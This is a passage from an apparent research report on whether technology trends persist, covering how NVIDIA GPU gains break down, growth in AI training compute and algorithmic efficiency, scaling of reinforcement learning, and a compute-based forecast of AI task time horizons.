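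Many of Farmer and Lafond's series are shorter than the average plateau that AI Impacts found, so a technology could have spent its whole series on a plateau. Farmer and Lafond would have dropped such a technology, because they studied only technologies that were improving. They started with 66 and removed 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, among them nuclear power, crude oil, gas pipelines and corn. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means that about one in five of the original series had no reliable trend.

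Some technologies that later stalled can look steady in these samples because their data end too early. Hard disk costs fell by about 44 percent a year over the 20 years covered, so nearly all of that series must come from before the decline stalled after 2011. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, and most of the chemical data come from a book published in 1972, too early to show any effect of the oil crises.

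A longer data series can show a trend bending upward. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that storage, bandwidth and computing speed all grew faster than exponentially over a long enough period. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 forecasting studies and notes that no method is generally accepted as the best, partly because the choice depends on the available data.

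### Redefining the measure

People can also keep a trend straight by changing what it refers to. People quote Moore's law with a doubling time of one year (Moore's original figure), two years (his revision) or 18 months (a popular figure often applied to computer performance instead of components). Over ten years, these give gains of about 1,000-fold, 32-fold and 100-fold, respectively. Almost any fast-improving chip measure will come close to one of them.

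*Be Absolute For Death*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, shows how easily different versions of Moore's law get mixed up. It first describes the law as a count of transistors on a wafer, then as a rule that computers double in power, or halve in cost, every 18 months. It then credits the law with a billionfold increase in density over 50 years, which is one doubling every 20 months. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about a ten-billionfold increase.

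Sood and colleagues quote Moore's 1995 remark that Moore's law had come to mean "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that looks straight on a log plot. No trend can contradict a law defined this way, because the definition excludes any measure that stops looking straight. They conclude that a law without a fixed slope is open to hindsight bias.

Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how people extended Moore's argument about the cost of making chips to processor performance, then to the economics of computing, and finally to social development, often far beyond the assumptions that had supported it. Tuomi notes that people have often cited Moore's law alongside evidence that contradicts it, which he takes as a sign that the law expresses a belief about the nature of progress.

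Some changes of measure are sensible, such as counting the work of all of a chip's cores once chip makers had added more. But switching only after the old measure slows creates a selection effect. A trend that keeps the same name through these switches appears never to have stalled, even though each measure may have at some point.

Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, openly searched for a measure that would produce a regular trend. They studied more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles, and found no obvious regularity in properties such as the energy of the projectile. They therefore multiplied four properties together, each raised to a power:

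measure = k × (muzzle velocity)^a × (range)^b × (projectile mass)^c × (rate of fire)^d

The powers in the formula and the shape of the trend were fitted at the same time, which produced a smooth, faster-than-exponential trend in weapons over 800 years. Whether the result measures performance is left open. Because the formula was chosen for its regularity, the trend's smoothness is not independent evidence that weapons improved steadily. The same caution applies to composite indices of AI capability. A fairer test would fix the powers using weapons up to a date such as 1900, then check whether later weapons continue the same curve.

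### How often straight trends persist

Farmer and Lafond's model gives the best available estimate of whether a steady trend will continue, because they tested its errors on thousands of forecasts. The median technology in their sample became about 7 percent cheaper each year. If a technology has kept up that pace for 15 years, with shocks typical for its rate of improvement, the model gives about a 20 percent chance that it will make less than half the expected progress, on a log scale, over the next decade. The chance that it will make no progress is about 5 percent.

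These odds apply to the cost of products that were already improving and being tracked. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which leaves out inventions that failed early and products whose makers gave up. Cost data also exclude many performance records, such as airspeed, which could stall for decades while the price of an airline seat kept falling.

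The samples also can't show whether trends do worse after they become famous, as they should if people single out trends during unusually good runs. Testing this would require recording when each trend attracted attention and comparing its growth before and after, which none of these studies did. Farmer and Lafond's longer forecasts were slightly too optimistic, but that doesn't test the idea, because they applied the same rule to every improving technology, famous or not.

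## AI chips: number formats, tensor cores and memory bandwidth

AI systems run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with thousands of small calculating units that work at the same time. GPU speed has grown much faster than transistor density. If density doubles every two years, it rises 32-fold in a decade. From 2012 to 2022, the rated speed of the top data-center GPU from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rose about 1,000-fold for the arithmetic that AI needs, doubling about every year.

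In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, Merritt contrasts this with the era when engineers could rely on ever smaller transistors. Each new GPU now needs "fresh ingredients" that engineers have to invent and test. This is close to the succession account, and we can estimate what each ingredient contributed from the chips' published ratings.

### Dally's breakdown of the gain

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has twice split the gain into factors. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the K20X of 2012 with the H100 of 2022. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the comparison to the Blackwell generation, which NVIDIA announced in 2024. He gave no figure for larger instructions in the later talk, so the 13 in the table is the part of the gain that the other factors don't explain.

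| Driver | K20X to H100 | Doublings | K20X to Blackwell | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16-fold | 4.0 | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| Larger instructions (tensor cores) | 12.5-fold | 3.6 | About 13-fold | 3.7 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 3-fold | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros | 2-fold | 1.0 | 2-fold | 1.0 |
| Two chips in one package | | | 2-fold | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 5,000-fold | 12.3 |

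Dally found that moving from the 28-nanometer to the 4-nanometer manufacturing process improved performance per watt only threefold, although the names suggest a sevenfold improvement.

The gain came in uneven steps. Speed rose only 1.7-fold in the three years to late 2015, then nearly sixfold in the 14 months to mid-2017, when NVIDIA introduced tensor cores. The fivefold step from the H100 to Blackwell came almost entirely from using a shorter number format again and adding a second chip, which doubled the silicon.

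### Why shorter numbers are faster

A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights. To run it, a chip multiplies the weights by the input data and adds up the results, billions of times. The K20X did this with 32-bit numbers because NVIDIA had designed it for graphics and scientific computing. Later chips added fast circuits for 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers.

Multiplying two binary numbers, like long multiplication on paper, means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. That makes 1,024 pairs of bits for two 32-bit numbers, 64 for two 8-bit numbers and 16 for two 4-bit numbers, so the size of the circuit shrinks roughly with the square of the number of bits. In figures that Dally presented for an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit integer multiplier occupies 3,495 square micrometers and uses 3.1 picojoules per multiplication. An 8-bit one occupies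 282 square micrometers and uses 0.2 picojoules, so about 12 of them fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier.

In theory, halving the number of bits allows four times as many multiplications. Dally counted a factor of four for the step from 32 to 16 bits and another four for the step to 8. In the 2026 talk he described the step to 4 bits as almost another factor of four, but his total of 32 implies a factor of only two for that step.

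An adder's area and the energy needed to move a number across the chip or fetch it from memory fall only in proportion to the number of bits.

### Tensor cores and skipped zeros

Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers involved. On a GPU this uses about 30 picojoules, while multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a total uses 1.5. If each instruction covers one such multiply-add, 95 percent of the energy goes to overhead.

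Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small matrices, or grids of numbers, with a single instruction. The 2017 version multiplies two four-by-four matrices, which takes 64 multiply-adds. Together these use 110 picojoules for arithmetic, while the overhead is still 30, so the energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to 2.2. This 14-fold reduction is close to the factor of 12.5 in Dally's breakdown.

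Tensor cores cannot provide the same gain again. According to the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, overhead on current GPUs is down to about 11 percent, so removing all of it would make them at most about 12 percent more efficient. Tensor cores are one of this report's clearest examples of saturation because the remaining gain is easy to calculate.

Chips can also save work by skipping zeros. Many weights in a trained network are so small that developers can set them to zero with little harm. Dally and a colleague showed this in 2015, but Dally then spent four or five years looking for a practical way to exploit it, because irregularly placed zeros disrupt the flow of numbers through the chip. The solution was a regular pattern in which developers keep at most two of every four weights, retrain the network to compensate, and store only the remaining weights and their positions.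 This doubles the chip's rated speed, but only for networks prepared this way.

### Epoch AI's measurements

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, separates the drivers differently, by comparing AI chips from many manufacturers at a fixed 16-bit format. It found that their speed grew 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the growth in raw operations at only about 20 percent a year, so the underlying rate is uncertain. Over ten years, growth of 36 percent a year gives a 22-fold gain, while 20 percent gives a sixfold gain.

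Shorter number formats and tensor cores add further gains. Epoch AI found that, compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, chips are on average 6 times as fast with TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format for tensor cores), 11 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. It attributes about half of the overall improvement since these features appeared to the features themselves. In Dally's first breakdown, number formats, larger instructions and skipped zeros account for 87 percent of the doublings.

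Epoch AI's data on the K20X and H100 help explain the difference.

| Chip and type of arithmetic | Trillion operations per second | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| K20X, ordinary 32-bit | 3.9 | |
| H100, ordinary 32-bit | 67 | 17-fold |
| H100, 16-bit on tensor cores | 990 | 15-fold |
| H100, 8-bit on tensor cores | 2,000 | 2-fold |
| H100, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 4,000 | 2-fold |

The total is again about 1,000-fold, but the H100 is 17 times as fast as the K20X even without shorter formats or tensor cores. That 17-fold gain includes everything that improved the chip's ordinary arithmetic, including more transistors and higher power. Dally's corresponding figure is 2.5 because he counted only the improvement in performance per watt from better manufacturing.

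The K20X draws up to 235 watts and the H100 up to 700. Speed per watt therefore rose about 340-fold, and the remaining factor of three came from using more electricity. Dally's breakdown leaves out this increase in power, so at least one of his factors is too large to represent energy savings alone. The most likely one is the factor of 16 for shorter formats, since the H100 is only twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, not four times. The Next Platform, a site that covers data-center hardware, divided the same 1,000-fold gain into 2.5 for manufacturing and clock speed, 4 for shorter formats and 100 for the chip's design, so the split between formats and design depends on the accounting, though the total is reliable.

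Dally also followed NVIDIA's best chip in each generation, while Epoch AI's averages include slower designs. Epoch AI states that the H100 is 59 times as fast with 8-bit integers as with 32-bit numbers, but its table implies a factor of 30. The higher figure evidently includes the doubling from skipped zeros.

These are all peak ratings. Results from MLPerf, an independent set of speed tests, suggest that they are roughly right about the speedup from the A100 of 2020 to the H100. The H100 trained networks up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 did in its first tests, but better software had already made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. That leaves a speedup of about 2.7 times from the hardware, compared with 3.2 times in the ratings.

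Dally compares 32-bit operations in 2012 with 8-bit operations in 2022. This is reasonable if networks work equally well with either, but part of the gain then comes from changing what counts as an operation. The choice of format can also hide progress. In Epoch AI's data, 8-bit integer speed falls from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200, a Blackwell chip, to about 160 trillion on the later Blackwell Ultra, because NVIDIA had moved to other short formats.

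### Two halvings left

Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit.

| Bits per number | Distinct values | Bit pairs in one multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | About 4.3 billion | 1,024 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 256 |
| 8 | 256 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

If each of the two remaining halvings of number width doubles speed, as on the H100, the total gain left is fourfold. If each quadruples it, the gain is 16-fold. At one doubling a year, this would sustain the trend for two to four years. Dally pointed out that clever coding can store a number in less than one bit on average. That would reduce the memory and bandwidth needed, but it would probably help less with the arithmetic.

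Accuracy will probably set a limit before that. With 4-bit integers, rounding can change a value by as much as 33 percent. A 4-bit floating-point format, which stores a number in scientific notation, reduces the worst error to 13 percent. Blackwell's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also uses two techniques from Dally's research group. It cuts off the few extreme values so that the 16 available values cover the range where most of the numbers lie. It also gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number and makes NVFP4 strictly a 4.5-bit format. According to Dally, the result is almost as accurate as a 6-bit format.

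Training is more sensitive to rounding than running a finished network, because it makes many small adjustments to the weights, which a coarse format can round away. Chips partly avoid this by keeping running totals in a longer format. The first tensor cores, for example, multiplied 16-bit numbers but added the results in 32 bits.

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traced how quickly developers adopted short number formats for training. Two 16-bit formats were each used in about half of new models by their third year and became the default within five. If 8-bit training follows the same pattern, it could become standard around 2028. Keeping 4-bit training stable was still difficult. Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 models, and many leading developers no longer publish this information, so they may be further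 ahead than the data shows.

Slow adoption helps keep the trend in AI computing smooth. A new number format raises a chip's rated performance as soon as the chip is released, but its effect on actual training spreads over several years, during which the next format arrives. In the staircase model, this corresponds to wide, overlapping steps.

In 2026, Dally said that formats could go well below 4 bits and that there was room for "a bunch of doublings", though the easy steps were over. He knows NVIDIA's unreleased designs, but he also has an interest in customers expecting faster chips.

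### Memory bandwidth

A chip can calculate only as fast as numbers reach it. AI chips keep most of their numbers in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Reading a 32-bit number from ordinary memory outside the chip takes about 640 picojoules, more than 170 times the energy needed to multiply it.

When a language model writes text, it produces one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the weights that the model uses. With one user, the top speed is therefore:

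tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights

A model that uses 70 billion weights for every token has to read 70 gigabytes per token in an 8-bit format. The H100 reads 3.4 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most 49 tokens per second for one user. Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 chip, reads 19.2 terabytes per second, and the same weights take up 39 gigabytes in NVFP4, which raises the limit to about 490. These limits don't depend on arithmetic speed. Serving many users together lets the chip reuse each weight it reads, but each user then waits longer.

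Shorter number formats made the memory bandwidth bottleneck worse. Halving the bits per number can increase the multiplications a chip performs up to fourfold, but it only doubles how many numbers a given bandwidth delivers. At full 8-bit speed, the H100 performs about 590 operations for every number it reads from memory, and Rubin performs about 1,000 in NVFP4.

Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every four years across 47 AI chips. Bandwidth has since grown faster, rising 5.6-fold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, or doubling every 1.6 years.

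Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of component costs rose from about half in early 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Input substitution predicts this shift, because when arithmetic is no longer the bottleneck, spending moves to the part that is. In this case, staying on the trend also requires more total spending.

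### The chips of 2026

NVIDIA published a comparison of Rubin with Blackwell, and its product page gives revised figures for Rubin. The Blackwell figure for 16-bit speed comes from Epoch AI.

| | Blackwell | Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 208 billion | 336 billion | 1.6-fold |
| 64-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 40 | 33 | 0.8-fold |
| 16-bit speed (quadrillion per second) | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6-fold |
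| 4-bit speed for training (quadrillion per second) | 10 | 35 | 3.5-fold |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4-fold |
| Bandwidth of links between GPUs (terabytes per second) | 1.8 | 3 | 1.7-fold |

At 16 bits, Rubin's speed grew exactly in line with its transistor count. The gain at 4 bits was more than twice as large because NVIDIA devoted more of the chip to short formats and less to 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations. Shifting circuits to shorter formats speeds up AI, but this source of growth runs out once most of the chip's arithmetic circuits are used for the shortest usable format.

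NVIDIA also advertises a fivefold gain for running models, from Blackwell's 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second to 50 quadrillion. This overstates the improvement because, according to the product page, the 50 includes the gain from skipping zeros, while Blackwell's 10 appears not to. Dally's 5,000-fold gain implies that Blackwell reaches about 20 quadrillion when it skips zeros, so the like-for-like gain is about 2.5-fold.

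Power consumption has also risen. AgentWiki, a community-edited site and therefore a weak source, lists Rubin at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data center has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its supporting equipment. If AgentWiki's range is right, 16-bit speed per watt improved only 1.2- to 1.6-fold in the four years since the H100, although speed per chip rose fourfold. Most of the 16-bit gain would then have come from more silicon and more power. Speed per watt improved five- to sevenfold when comparing 4-bit training on Rubin with 8-bit training on the H100, so the shorter format still contributed a lot.

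The links between GPUs matter because large models don't fit on one chip. NVIDIA joins 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack that software can treat as a single large processor. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists the bandwidth of these links since 2016, when it was 0.16 terabytes per second. It has doubled about every 2.4 years, growing more slowly than the chips' rated speed has. Faster links reduce the time each GPU spends waiting for the others, though they don't make it calculate faster.

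Rubin's memory and links fell short of their targets. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, NVIDIA cut the listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second in September 2026, and the link bandwidth from 3.6 to 3, without announcing the change. The industry standard for HBM4, the new memory, provides 2 terabytes per second per stack, or 16 for the eight stacks on a Rubin GPU, and NVIDIA had been aiming well above that. Hardwareluxx attributes the slower links to electrical signals becoming unreliable at the planned frequency. The arithmetic ratings stayed the same, so a chart of peak speed doesn't show the shortfall.

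The benefit to customers is harder to measure. NVIDIA claims that Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell on one model. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Rubin would earn 39 percent more revenue per gigawatt than the best Blackwell Ultra system. The two figures measure different things against different systems, and a news item for investors is a weak source for the estimate. Still, the gap is a reason not to read the tenfold figure as a general gain in efficiency.

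Larger packages, the simplest way to add silicon, are also running into limits. NVIDIA showed Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, with four processor chips and 1 terabyte of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes reports that NVIDIA dropped the four-chip design because it was too complex to manufacture, and that it is testing versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce. NVIDIA had not confirmed either report. If they are accurate, the next step would depend more on shorter formats and better circuit design, where the easiest gains have already been made, or on buying more chips.

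## AI training inputs: compute, algorithms and reinforcement learning

Buying more chips has done more to increase AI training compute than making each chip faster. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time they run. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor grew, using 63 models published since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

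| Driver | Growth per year | Likely range | Doubling time | Share of the growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 1.3 years | About 40 percent |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 1.6 years | About 33 percent |
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 2.0 years | About 27 percent |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17-fold | 3.74 to 4.62 | 6 months | |

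The growth rates of the three drivers multiply to only 3.65-fold a year because Epoch AI lacked some figures for some models. All three drivers grew at the same time, as did those in Moore's 1975 breakdown.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a higher total for the largest language models, whose training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The newer estimate for growth in training time is lower, at 1.4-fold a year, so the number or speed of chips would have to have grown faster than in the table. But Epoch AI also found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers, which combines the number and speed of their chips, grew only 2.5-fold a year. Together, these two rates give growth of 3.5-fold a year, which is less than the fivefold total. Developers may be using a larger part of their machines for each run, and the samples differ, so the split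 among the drivers is less certain than the total.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from larger budgets. Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that, since 2023, each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance every year. Together these give 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, and spending accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings. Performance per dollar rose in steps, barely improving until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips grew to more than half of new spending.

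### A ceiling on training time

Training time is the driver with the clearest limit. A developer who starts a long run commits to today's chips and algorithms, while a rival who starts later can use better ones. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at rate g, and a run has to finish on a fixed date. A run that lasts T years starts T years earlier, so its useful size is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

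This is largest when T equals 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, which makes g about 1.4. The best training run length is therefore about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. On current trends, developers will reach this length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

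If training time stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in compute falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time rises from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Developers could compensate by buying chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centers. This would be input substitution, but it would cost more.

Chip supply also limits growth in computing power. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, have increased their computing power faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production.

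### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers usually estimate this gain the way Moore estimated cleverness, as the progress that the measured drivers leave unexplained. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

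capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures the return to compute and b the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute, to get the same improvement without better algorithms. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls about sixfold a year.

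This figure has a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Its value of 0.20 for Meta's Llama 2 models implies a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, while its value of 0.12 for Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They got a ninefold gain when they used the models with the best algorithms of their time instead of the most capable models. The threefold figure in Epoch AI's training time calculation has a range of two to six.

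On Ho and colleagues' scale, the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms would have provided about 0.3 of those units even with constant compute, which is roughly half of the progress, with a range from less than a fifth to nearly all of it.

Compute and algorithms may not be separate drivers of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the same algorithmic improvement can yield a larger gain in a larger training run, so measured efficiency rises steadily as runs grow, even if researchers do not make discoveries at a steady rate. The experiments covered only some of the known improvements, but if the argument is right, part of the gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms comes from the growth in compute.

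### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Until 2024, developers spent nearly all of their training compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. One form of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful kinds of answers more likely. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Developers now had two more drivers to scale up, RL compute and the amount of reasoning at run time.

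Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Pre-training had typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that new post-training techniques let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched by one that needed $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

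OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and competitors were close behind. OpenAI's total research compute probably still grew. Its spending on compute for experiments and final training runs rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The fivefold annual growth in training compute is for the largest runs, which do not always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by about 56. The compute trend therefore looks unbroken when charted for the largest runs, but would show a slowdown if charted for the most capable models.

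Pre-training had not clearly saturated when developers moved away from it. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated the returns to pre-training from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5, with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, performed at least as well as the trend implied. Researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models. SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of OpenAI's progress came from post-training. OpenAI has not confirmed this in detail, but the report fits input substitution well.

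### Whether reinforcement learning was a one-time gain

RL was cheap to scale up partly because developers had spent so little on it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that this advantage was about to end. He estimated the returns to RL compute from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times as much RL compute raised o1's accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. The same gain takes 100 times as much compute at run time.

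Each tenfold increase in RL compute brings a similar gain in accuracy, but it raises total training compute by a larger factor when RL is already large compared with pre-training.

| RL compute, compared with pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.01 | |
| 10 percent | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| Equal | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5-fold |
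| 100 times | 101 | 9.2-fold |

In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row. Ord thought that other companies were close and that only one more tenfold increase would be cheap.

Once RL dominates the training budget, RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, so growth should slow even if the returns to RL stay the same. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, or three tenfold steps a year. Total training compute grows fivefold a year, which is 0.7 of a tenfold step, so RL's yearly contribution would fall by about three-quarters. Models would keep their gains, but the trend line would return to a lower slope. In May 2025 Epoch AI expected RL to reach the limit of available compute within about a year.

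Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how much Ord's charts can show, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 chart and Ord had only a few points from which to read the slope. Better methods can also raise the returns. In one set of experiments, an improved RL algorithm more than doubled the slope, though at a much smaller scale. Reasoning at run time also gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to answer about 27 percent of a set of research-level mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 answered about the same share with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost.

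Experiments on the returns to RL have since become more systematic. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-curves to the results of experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. The ceiling of such a curve is hard to estimate because it appears only after very long training.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by studying the rising part of the curve. They pre-trained small models on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Before saturation, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same amount to the share of puzzles solved, and that amount was larger for models with more pre-training. For a model with 20 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), the best share of the training budget to use for RL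 rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew. A small language model trained on mathematics also gained more from RL after more pre-training.

These results suggest that pre-training and RL support each other, as Ge and colleagues assumed. A developer can shift money from one to the other for a while, but neglecting pre-training eventually lowers the returns to RL.

RL may also have a ceiling that depends on the base model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) compared a model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. If RL mainly teaches a model to choose its better strategies more often, the gains end once it nearly always chooses them. But 12.7 percent of the solutions after RL used a strategy that none of the earlier attempts at the same question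 had used. These strategies may be new, or too rare to have appeared in 16 attempts.

Meta reports smooth gains from RL in its Muse Spark model, including on tasks outside the training data. These self-reported results do not contradict Ord, because the gains on the training data were proportional to the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain still took a tenfold increase in compute.

Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, has shown no slowdown so far. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Either RL still had room to grow, its methods improved, or other drivers took over. Ord's argument about costs may still be right, but the end of cheap scaling has not yet slowed the trend.

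### A single steady input

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) explains AI progress by growth in compute rather than by a succession of techniques. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research organization METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's total research compute, which includes experiments and final training runs, also formed a nearly straight line on a log plot, with almost the same slope as the time horizon trend.

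Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the compute for the final training run, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and E is the compute for experiments. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder further improvement gets as algorithms improve. Charles Jones used the same kind of equation for ideas, with researchers in place of compute.

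Dividing the second equation by A shows that the percentage growth of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so algorithms settle at a growth rate of λ/β times that of experimental compute. If final runs and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the result is:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

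γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute. It could change as models improve. But if time horizon and research compute have both grown at constant rates, and λ/β is fixed, γ must have been constant too. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute. If compute growth halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Within a family, the algorithms are the same and only the compute varies, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They fitted one shared slope to 30 points covering about a ten-thousandfold range of compute. It explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after they gave each group of points its own intercept.

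The line leveled off somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text. The smaller models got more text for their size and so used their compute less efficiently. Part of the early rise would then reflect better use of compute as well as more of it. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same pre-training performance, the R² rose to 0.949.

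The test is weaker than these figures suggest. The points come from two families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from other tests. A curve whose slope declines with compute fits slightly better than the straight line, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the test also can't distinguish this model from others in which γ is constant. It gives another estimate of algorithmic efficiency, a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with a statistical range of about 2 to 37.

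The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the time before them falls in the period of slower compute growth. In the version with a declining slope, even one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

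The forecast depends on the assumption that compute, not labor, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if the model included human researchers, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Leaving out AI researchers matters more, because the model then excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without more compute. If such a loop started, progress would no longer be tied to compute.

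### Comparing the two accounts

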